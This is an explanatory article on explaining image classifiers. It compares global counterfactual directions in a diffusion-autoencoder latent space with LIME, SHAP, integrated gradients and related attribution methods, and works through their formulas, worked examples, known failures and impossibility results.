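# Explaining an image classifier with global counterfactual directions, and how this compares with LIME, SHAP and other local attributions

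## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a class, such as "young" or "old" for a photograph of a face, or "healthy" or "sick" for a leaf. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. Training instead adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits a large set of labelled examples. The trained network often works very well, but people can hardly tell from its weights how it reaches its output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what that output depends on.

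Many of the field's best-known tools explain one prediction at a time. LIME and SHAP, for example, give each feature of an input a number for its contribution to a single prediction. This kind of explanation is called an attribution, and it is local because it covers only that prediction. A global counterfactual direction is a single fixed change, defined inside a model that generates images, that alters the classifier's decision on most images in a dataset. It is a global explanation because it covers the classifier's behaviour across the dataset.

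### Scores, thresholds and access

A two-class classifier computes one number for each image, the score, and compares it with a threshold. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses an age classifier as its running example and sets the threshold at zero, so a positive score means "young" and a negative one "old". With more than two classes, the network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Each possible image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. The images whose score equals the threshold form a surface, the decision boundary, and changing the classifier's decision means moving an image across it.

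The weights determine where the boundary runs, but a network of realistic size has too many to work it out by reading them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student. Even with only two hidden layers of twenty neurons, it had 941 weights. Most explanations are therefore post-hoc, meaning that an analyst studies the finished classifier's behaviour, without changing the classifier, to work out what its output depends on.

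How the analyst can do this depends on their access to the model. Black-box access means sending in images and reading the scores, as a customer does with a model behind a web interface. White-box access also includes the weights, which let the analyst compute the gradient, the rate at which the score would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient shows which small change to all the pixels together would move the score most, while a black-box analyst has to find that change by trial and error, over many queries. "Black box" can also mean any model that people cannot understand, which is the sense used in the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper. The person who receives their explanation doesn't need to know the model's internal logic, but the search that produces it uses gradients.

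### The counterfactual objective

A standard example of a counterfactual explanation is a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have got the loan. The explanation states one way the decision depends on the facts, without describing how the model works. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) introduces the same idea with a hiring experiment in which faculty members received identical résumés under the name John or Jennifer and were significantly more likely to favour John. The experimenters varied only one attribute, so that attribute made the difference.

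For an image classifier, a counterfactual is a changed version of an image, close to the original, on which the classifier decides differently. Sobieski and Biecek give the usual way to search for one. Let *x* be the original, a face that the classifier calls young, and let *x̃* be a candidate. The search looks for the candidate with the lowest value of

$$L(\tilde{x}) = f(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \cdot s(x, \tilde{x})$$

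The first term, *f*, is the classifier's score, and lowering it pushes the face toward "old". Minimizing *f* alone could produce any old face, including a stranger's, so the second term, *s*, measures the distance between the candidate and the original. Minimizing only *s* would return the original unchanged. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the original scores 2 and there are two candidates: A, a slight change, with score −0.5 and distance 0.2, and B, a heavy one, with score −3 and distance 0.6. At λ = 5, B has the lowest total (0, against 0.5 for A), even though A already crosses the threshold, because the formula doesn't stop the search there. At λ = 10, A has the lowest total, 1.5, against 3 for B and 2 for the unchanged face. At λ = 20, the unchanged face has the lowest total, so the search returns no counterfactual.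 The position of λ matters when comparing papers, because Wachter and colleagues attach it to the score term (for them, the squared gap between the score and a target), where a larger λ makes a change of decision more certain but the counterfactual less close to the original.

The usual choice for *s* is LPIPS, a distance that *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced. It is a weighted sum of the differences between a trained vision network's internal activations on the two images, with the weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. Even before that fitting, network distances of this kind agreed with people's judgments 67 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a pixel-by-pixel distance, which counts a blurred photograph as nearly unchanged.

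A counterfactual should stay as close as possible to the original input, because people can mistake unnecessary changes for causes. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a refused loan applicant who is shown an alternative application that would have succeeded. It includes the change that matters, but it also changes the applicant's gender from female to male, which has no effect on the model. The applicant would naturally think gender was a cause. The changes in a counterfactual that is only close enough are together sufficient to alter the decision, but some may be unnecessary. Likewise, when a counterfactual face has different skin, eyebrows and background, some of these changes may have no effect on the classifier's decision.

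### Why the nearest image is a poor explanation

If the search runs directly on pixels, it tends to find changes that nobody can see, so the classifier's answer flips from "young" to "old" while the two photographs look identical. Such an image is an adversarial example, and computer scientists had studied these as a security problem for some years before anyone proposed counterfactuals as explanations. Adversarial examples and counterfactuals share the same mathematics. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest decision-changing perturbation of an image "a counterfactual by a different name", and Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for producing each are equivalent.

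For explanation, a useful counterfactual flips the classifier's decision through a change people can recognise and name, whereas an adversarial example flips it through a change they cannot see or cannot interpret. Freiesleben proposes a sharper criterion, that an adversarial example must be misclassified. In his thought experiment, a perfect classifier of handwritten digits has counterfactuals, since every 3 has some nearest 9, but it has no adversarial examples, because every image it classifies as a 9 is one.

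The two criteria give different results in the cases an auditor cares about most. If adding glasses to a young face makes the classifier answer "old", the new image explains something, because anyone can see the change. The answer is also wrong, since glasses don't make a person older. Freiesleben allows a counterfactual's predicted label to be right or wrong, so such an image may count as both an explanation and an error.

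Researchers disagree about why invisible changes to an image can change a classifier's prediction. Freiesleben argues that training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest point across the decision boundary is probably far from any training data, where the classifier's output is unreliable. He also reports a rival view, from Ilyas and colleagues, that the invisible patterns predict the label in the training data and that classifiers use them. If this view is right, an adversarial example shows something true about the classifier in a form people cannot interpret, and any method that allows only visible changes will omit this part of the classifier's behaviour.

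Wachter and colleagues recognised early on that making a counterfactual a possible image is at least as important as keeping it close to the original. They doubted that counterfactuals could be reliable explanations for photographs until someone found a way to characterise real images.

### A face, its latent vector and a smile

Generative models provide such a characterisation. An encoder network turns a photograph, say of a woman with a neutral expression, into a list of numbers called the latent vector. In the face model of *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018), this vector has 1,024 entries. A generator network turns the vector back into a picture of nearly the same face. Every possible vector is a point in the latent space, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

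The direction for smiling is the average latent vector of 1,000 smiling faces minus the average for 1,000 faces without a smile. Adding this "smile vector" to the woman's latent vector and running the generator produces an image of the same woman smiling. Subtracting it makes her frown. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016), adding larger multiples of the vector smoothly changes a man's face from neutral to smiling, and a smiling woman loses her smile while only the shape of her mouth changes.

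Sobieski and Biecek use a later design, the diffusion autoencoder, which Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021). It splits the latent code into a short vector of 512 numbers, which holds the overall appearance of the face, and a much larger code, the same size as the image, which holds fine detail such as how individual hairs lie. Edits are made to the short vector, so a search covers 512 values instead of the 196,608 in a colour image 256 pixels square. Preechakul and colleagues also found that moving in a straight line between the short vectors of two faces gradually changes the pose, background and features from one face to the other, and the idea of a direction depends on this smoothness.

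The labels "smile" and "no smile" define the smile vector, so it doesn't depend on any classifier. A counterfactual direction uses the classifier's score instead of those labels. It points to where the classifier's decision changes, and the analyst finds out afterwards what that change looks like on a face. The generator keeps the search among images that resemble real faces, but it also limits the search to changes it can produce.

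### Two questions about an age classifier

An explanation of a classifier can show which features affected a single prediction, or which change would alter the classifier's decisions across the dataset.

Even many explanations of single predictions can fail to explain the whole model, as the law-school network shows. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for each student to get an average predicted grade, and only the explanations for black students included a change of race. A reader who saw only the white students' explanations would have concluded that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual which leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute is irrelevant.

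An explanation of one prediction by an age classifier is often a heatmap laid over the photograph, perhaps with a bright patch around the eyes. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper from a team at Google, points out that such a map shows where a change might affect the result but not how the area should change. The patch around the eyes, for example, could indicate wrinkles or spectacles. The paper also notes that heatmaps are poor at showing properties such as size or colour, which have no single location.

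The team's own system, StylEx, can explain both a single prediction and the whole model with the same set of attributes. It leaves the trained classifier unchanged, trains a generator that takes the classifier's output into account, and finds individual latent coordinates that move the score. To explain a perceived-age classifier across the dataset, the researchers ranked these coordinates by their average effect over many faces. Every participant in a user study described the top one with the word "glasses". The researchers then ranked the same coordinates by their effect on one photograph. Five changed the score considerably, and they were not the ones at the top of the average ranking. This is only one face, but the classifier, generator and candidate attributes were the same in both rankings, so the difference comes from measuring effects on one image instead of averaging over many.

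StylEx needs several attributes to cover a dataset. Changing up to ten of them flipped the classifier's decision on 93.9 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen faces. Sobieski and Biecek flipped 96 percent with a single direction, though they used a different age classifier and the celebrity photographs of the CelebA-HQ dataset. The direction is harder to describe, and they found it difficult to name any one attribute that changed in every image. It altered the skin and the area of the mouth on one woman, but mainly the upper lip on two men. They suggest that the upper lip may change because moustaches are a mark of older men in the photographs. This is a guess about what the classifier learned, and the 96 percent flip rate is not evidence for it.

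## What LIME, SHAP and gradient attributions compute, and how far to trust them

A bright patch around the eyes in an age classifier's heatmap means that the pixels or regions there have high attributions. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods compute attributions differently, so their maps for the same photograph and classifier can differ considerably. Each method compares the classifier's score on the photograph with its scores on other images, and many of the problems below come from the choice of those images.

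### LIME: greying out parts of the picture

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for black-box access. For a photograph, it has five steps:

1. A standard algorithm divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. A row of ones and zeros records which superpixels each copy keeps.
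3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. Each copy gets a weight, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros, with nearer copies counting for more. It first picks *K* superpixels with lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those *K* by least squares.

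The *K* coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.2 means that, in the linear model, keeping that superpixel visible adds 0.2 to the score. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the classifier, *g* the linear model, π the weights, *L* the weighted squared error and Ω a penalty that rules out more than *K* coefficients.

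In one example from the LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave its highest probability, 0.32, to "electric guitar" for a picture that contained an acoustic guitar. The superpixels that LIME selected for this class showed the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was easy to understand.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on small classifiers of product reviews, which they had trained to use at most ten words for any review. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them on average. This is good evidence for LIME on simple text models, but images are harder to handle because a patch removed from a photograph has to be replaced with something, while a word can just be deleted.

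To hide a patch of an image, Ribeiro and colleagues filled it with grey. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LIME as filling the patch with the average of neighbouring pixels. The choice of fill can change the explanation. Suppose an age classifier responds to grey hair. If LIME fills a patch of hair with the average colour around it, the hair stays grey, the score barely changes and the patch gets a coefficient near zero. A black fill would look more like a young person's hair, so the same patch could get a large coefficient.

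LIME can't explain some behaviour, whatever it uses to fill the hidden superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that counterfactual images can show such changes in colour or image quality. LIME can also fail when the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the photograph. The analyst can detect this by measuring how well LIME's linear model predicts the classifier's scores for the altered copies.

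### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

SHAP borrows a solution from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee treat the features of an input as the players and the score as the payoff. Let *F* be the set of all features, and let *v*(*S*) be the average score when only the features in the subset *S* have their known values and the others vary. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

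$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the amount that feature *i* adds once the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. A SHAP value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orderings.

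For example, a model has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1). With neither feature known, the average output is 0.25, because one of the four possible inputs gives 1. The average is 0.5 once either feature is known to be 1, and 1 once both are. Revealing feature 1 first therefore raises the average by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and revealing it second raises it by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Feature 1's SHAP value is the mean of these two increases, 0.375. Feature 2 has the same value, and the two add up to 0.75, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.25.

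The same calculation for all four inputs gives:

| Input | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 | Output if only feature 1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

SHAP values divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. They don't predict what happens when a feature changes, which is what a counterfactual shows. At (1, 1), changing feature 1 lowers the output by 1, much more than its SHAP value of 0.375. At (0, 0), feature 1 has a SHAP value of −0.125, but changing it alone has no effect because feature 2 is still 0.

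The main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive way of assigning contributions to features has three properties. The contributions must sum to the score minus the average score, a missing feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, its attribution must not fall. LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, violate the first property, the third or both.

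Exact SHAP values need the score for every subset of features, which for 50 superpixels means about 10¹⁵ subsets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them with a weighted regression like LIME's. For a copy that keeps *k* of *M* superpixels, the weight is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

LIME gives most weight to copies near the original image, whereas Kernel SHAP gives as much weight to almost entirely blank copies as to nearly intact ones. With ten superpixels, Kernel SHAP weights a copy that keeps one superpixel as heavily as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times as heavily as a copy that keeps five.

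Defining *v*(*S*) also requires choosing how to fill in the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee let them vary as they do in data that match the known features, so the missing half of a bearded face would come from other bearded faces. This variation is hard to estimate, so the usual shortcut treats the features as independent and draws the unknown ones from background data, which can produce combinations that no real input has.

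### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

With white-box access, the analyst can use gradients instead of altered copies. The simplest gradient attribution uses each pixel's gradient as its attribution, but this fails where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no attribution, even though only that feature could have raised the output.

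Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image *x′* to the photograph *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the score and *i* is a pixel value. The usual baseline is a black image, so the path is the photograph gradually brightening from black. Between 20 and 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well. The attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

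The choice of baseline matters as much here as the choice of fill does in LIME. Because the formula multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution with a black baseline, however strongly the classifier depends on it. If an age classifier relies on black sunglasses, the lenses will be blank in that map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but many images can meet that condition, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question.

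Integrated gradients, like SHAP, is justified by axioms, but its justification is less settled. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method. The axioms still don't determine which method to use. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley's method attributes half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

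### From many local attributions to one summary

To describe a whole classifier with these methods, an analyst has to combine explanations of many predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure, submodular pick, chooses a few explanations for a person to read. It builds a table of absolute LIME coefficients, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and takes the square root of each column total as that feature's importance. It then repeatedly picks the input whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered, until it has as many explanations as the reader has time for. The chosen set always covers at least 63 percent of the importance that the best set of the same size would cover.

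In one test, people who weren't machine learning experts tried to choose the better of two classifiers that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One was more accurate on the original test data (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3 percent against 69.0). People who saw LIME explanations usually chose the classifier that did better on the new pages, and did so more often when submodular pick selected the examples than when the examples were selected at random.

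Photographs are harder to compare than posts because a word means much the same in every post, while the seventh superpixel of one photograph has nothing to do with the seventh of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing superpixels by features such as colour histograms, but leave this for later work.

A common summary for tabular data is each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. In the two-feature model above, which needs both features, feature 1 has absolute values of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, which average 0.25. Feature 2 has the same mean. Both means are also 0.25 in a model that outputs the average of the two features, where each feature counts separately. They are 0.25 again in a model that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is 1, where the effect of one feature reverses with the value of the other. The summary therefore can't show how the features work together.

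Averaging attributions also makes a feature look minor if it matters for only part of the dataset, as race did for the black students in Wachter and colleagues' law-school network. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* reduces this problem by clustering. It treats each local attribution as a ranking of features, groups similar rankings, and presents a typical one from each group, so a group of inputs that the model treats differently can have its own ranking. Clustering heatmaps is meaningful only with some way to match regions between photographs.

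### Whether the heatmap depends on the trained weights

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the outlines in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

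Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, and so did GradCAM maps, which use gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

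The result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the maps were also similar to the originals when the signs of the attributions were ignored. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The formula helps explain why the outline remained, since it multiplies each summed gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, these differences are the photograph's own pixel values, which random weights don't affect.

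*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives the strongest reply, showing that the test results depend on the data. It uses tasks built so that several objects appear in each image but only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In another repeat of the test, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs is still a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the method always ignores the network.

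Passing the test also proves little, because it shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights. A map of pure noise computed from the weights would pass, since it would change completely when the weights changed. Researchers sometimes read too much into a pass. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own heatmaps, finds little similarity after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

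### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP depend on the classifier's scores for altered inputs that often look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide discrimination. They built classifiers that decided entirely by race or gender, then added a detector trained to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP would generate. The biased classifier handled the records that the detector identified as real, and a harmless classifier that used an unrelated feature handled the rest.

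They tested the attack on three tabular datasets, covering criminal defendants in Florida, violent crime in US communities, and German loan applicants. Against LIME, the attack made an unrelated feature rank first in every test explanation for the first two datasets, and made the loan-rate feature rank first in 91 percent of those for the third. The disguised classifier also made the same decisions on real records as the openly biased one.

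The attack was less effective against SHAP. With one unrelated feature, it removed race or gender from first place in 84 percent of cases for the defendants, 100 percent for the communities and 85 percent for the loan applicants. With two unrelated features, it succeeded in only 67 percent of cases for the defendants and 71 percent for the communities. Slack and colleagues explain this by the requirement that SHAP values add up to the full difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread attribution over several features. The disguised classifiers used against SHAP also matched the biased ones less closely, agreeing on only 75 to 91 percent of test records.

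The attack arguably exploits the shortcut of treating features as independent. Filling in missing features from realistic data, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, would leave the detector much less to detect, but it creates a different error. Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's output is simply the first feature. For the input (1, 1), independent filling correctly attributes 0.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Realistic filling attributes 0.25 to each, because the first feature can be inferred from the second. An auditor could then conclude that the model uses the second feature, which it ignores.

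Work on defences continues, and *SHLIME* (2025) specifically targets this attack. Most classifiers don't contain a detector built to deceive auditors, and Slack and colleagues didn't test image classifiers. But altered images can mislead even when nobody intends it, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a score may drop after pixels change simply because the network never saw anything like the new image in training.

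### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often compare several methods, hoping they will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, ordered those features differently, or gave them opposite signs. They mostly ignored differences in the raw numbers, because the methods measure different things.

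Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. For a standard image network, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked superpixels very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.001. The two correlations are calculated over different units, so they don't show that LIME and SHAP are more accurate than gradient methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP also fit the same kind of linear model to the network's scores for copies of the image with superpixels missing, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either ranking.

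In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to this photograph, while integrated gradients accounts for the whole difference in the model's output between the photograph and a black image. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports that methods that satisfy the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions. SmoothGrad doesn't satisfy completeness, one of those axioms, so its disagreement with integrated gradients is consistent with this. Someone who needs to know what a change to the photograph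 would do should therefore choose a method that measures that, rather than take a majority vote among methods, which could favour the wrong quantity.

Another response is to train the classifier so that different explanation methods agree. The 2023 paper *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* makes the amount of disagreement a setting that the developer controls during training. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a finished classifier, and two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

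Even a single method can rank features differently after the model is retrained. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do. One trained model may rely mainly on the first, and an equally accurate one mainly on the second. A ranking that puts one feature above the other cannot then stay the same for both models and be faithful to each. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general result of this kind. The result matters most to a company that retrains its classifier regularly and expects stable explanations. An auditor with one fixed classifier may still get a ranking that is faithful to it.

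### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that changing it would do nothing, though many people read attributions this way. The result applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete here if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score on the baseline data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

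The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two claims about the model near this input, for example that raising a feature raises the score or that it lowers it. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of accepting the first claim among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the same for the second claim. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

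A coin toss already gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The result requires that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline data lies outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline is outside that range for most pixels. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. This is true of neural networks of moderate size but not of linear models, whose behaviour SHAP and integrated gradients recover exactly.

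Two models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A outputs the feature itself, so its output goes from 0 to 1. Model B rises from 0 to a peak of 2 at 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at the input. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, because both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The user wanted to know about this local behavior and cannot infer it from the attribution, which is fixed by comparing the input with a distant baseline.

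Bilodeau and colleagues also show that attributions can fail outside this worst case, including on real trained networks. They prove that, for a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features up or down by as much as a tenth of their range. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which way the score would move and at finding the features the model is sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

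The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels at a time, but people usually read a heatmap by region. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence against explanations that use superpixels, although the theorem extends to groups of features. Complete attributions also have legitimate uses. Sundararajan and colleagues mention insurance premiums, where a customer may want to see how the total is divided among the facts about them. The theorem is a problem only when someone uses that division to predict what would happen if the facts changed.

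To learn how a model responds to changes in its input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making those changes and querying the model. They calculate that, if the model's score can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to tell whether it depends on ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and more than 90 percent sensitivity. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test a whole photograph this way. A counterfactual search also queries the classifier on changed images but tries only a small selection of the possible changes.

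## One direction for all inputs, with a step for each

A global direction restricts the counterfactual search for each input to a single line through that input. The direction is the same for every input, and only the distance moved along it differs. The result is one change and a list of distances, which is short enough to show to a person. But a direction can change the decision on most of a dataset and still have almost nothing to do with the classifier, so it needs to be defined carefully.

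### Definition and flip rate

Let *z* be an input, either a row of a table or the latent vector of an image, and let *h*(*z*) be the classifier's decision on it. (For a latent vector, this means the decision on the image that the generator draws from it.) Let *Z* be a set of inputs that the classifier puts in the same class. Choose a vector *d* of length 1 and a maximum step *K*. The direction flips an input if the decision at *z* + α*d* differs from the decision at *z* for some step α between 0 and *K*. The flip rate is the share of *Z* that the direction flips:

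$$R_K(d) = \frac{\bigl|\{z \in Z : h(z + \alpha d) \neq h(z) \text{ for some } 0 \le \alpha \le K\}\bigr|}{|Z|}$$

A global direction is a single vector *d* that flips the classifier's prediction for most inputs in *Z* within a stated limit *K*. Sobieski and Biecek's Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD) uses such a vector in latent space and runs a separate line search to find the step size for each image. Researchers working with tabular data usually call the share of inputs that flip "coverage".

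Plotting the flip rate against *K* gives a curve that starts at zero and never falls, because a longer range includes all the shorter steps. The curve is more informative than any one flip rate because two directions may both reach 95 percent, one with short steps and the other only at the far end of the range.

### Why the maximum step belongs in the definition

Suppose the score is linear, *w*·*z* + *b*, and the classifier answers "positive" when it is above zero. A step α along *d* changes the score by α(*w*·*d*). If *w*·*d* is below zero, the score of a positive input falls steadily and reaches the threshold at

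$$\alpha^* = \frac{w \cdot z + b}{-\,w \cdot d}$$

This step is finite for every input, so the direction flips all of them if the step can be any size. Half of all possible directions have *w*·*d* below zero, so someone who knows nothing about the classifier and picks a direction at random has an even chance of a 100 percent flip rate.

Better directions need shorter steps. The best direction, −*w*, points straight at the boundary, and a direction at an angle θ to it needs steps 1/cos θ times as long. In a latent space of 512 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component along *w* of about 1/√512, or 0.044, so it needs steps about 23 times as long as those along −*w*.

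For example, suppose *w* has length 1 and the scores of the positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4. With a maximum step of 4, the best direction flips every input, while a typical random direction that lowers the score flips only the 4 percent with scores below about 0.18. With a maximum step of 100, both directions flip every input. A flip rate therefore means little without its maximum step, and random directions make a useful control.

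*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) avoids a search by approximating the classifier with a linear one in the latent space. It then calculates the step along a chosen direction *v* that exactly reverses the sign of *w*·*z*. The formula divides by *w*·*v*, so the step becomes very large when *v* is nearly perpendicular to *w*.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) extends the linear result to cases where some features are harder to change than others. If two features have equal weight in the score but one is twice as hard to change, the easiest direction moves that feature a quarter as far as the other. The direction is the same for every input, and only the length of the step depends on the input's score. Ley and colleagues add that only a flat boundary guarantees this. Where the boundary curves, one direction may suit some inputs much better than others.

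### Leaving a class and entering it

Flip rates also depend on which class the inputs start in. Suppose a classifier with two features labels points inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin "A" and all other points "B". A medical test that counts as normal only if every measurement is within range has roughly this shape. Every A point leaves the circle within a step of 2, the circle's diameter, in any direction. If the A points are spread evenly over the disc, the flip rate in every direction is 31 percent at a maximum step of 0.5, 61 percent at 1 and 100 percent at 2.

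Moving points into the disc is much harder. If eight B points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2, starting at angle 0, and all move along the direction (1, 0), only the point at (−2, 0) enters the disc, so the flip rate is 12.5 percent. The point at (2, 0) moves away, and the other six miss the disc because they stay at least 1.41 from the horizontal axis. Reversing the direction to (−1, 0) brings in only the point at (2, 0). Even the best direction, which points from midway between two neighbouring points towards the centre, brings in just two of the eight.

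With equal numbers of A and B points, the combined flip rate for (1, 0) would be 56 percent. That number doesn't show that the direction always works one way and rarely works the other, so papers should report the two flip rates separately.

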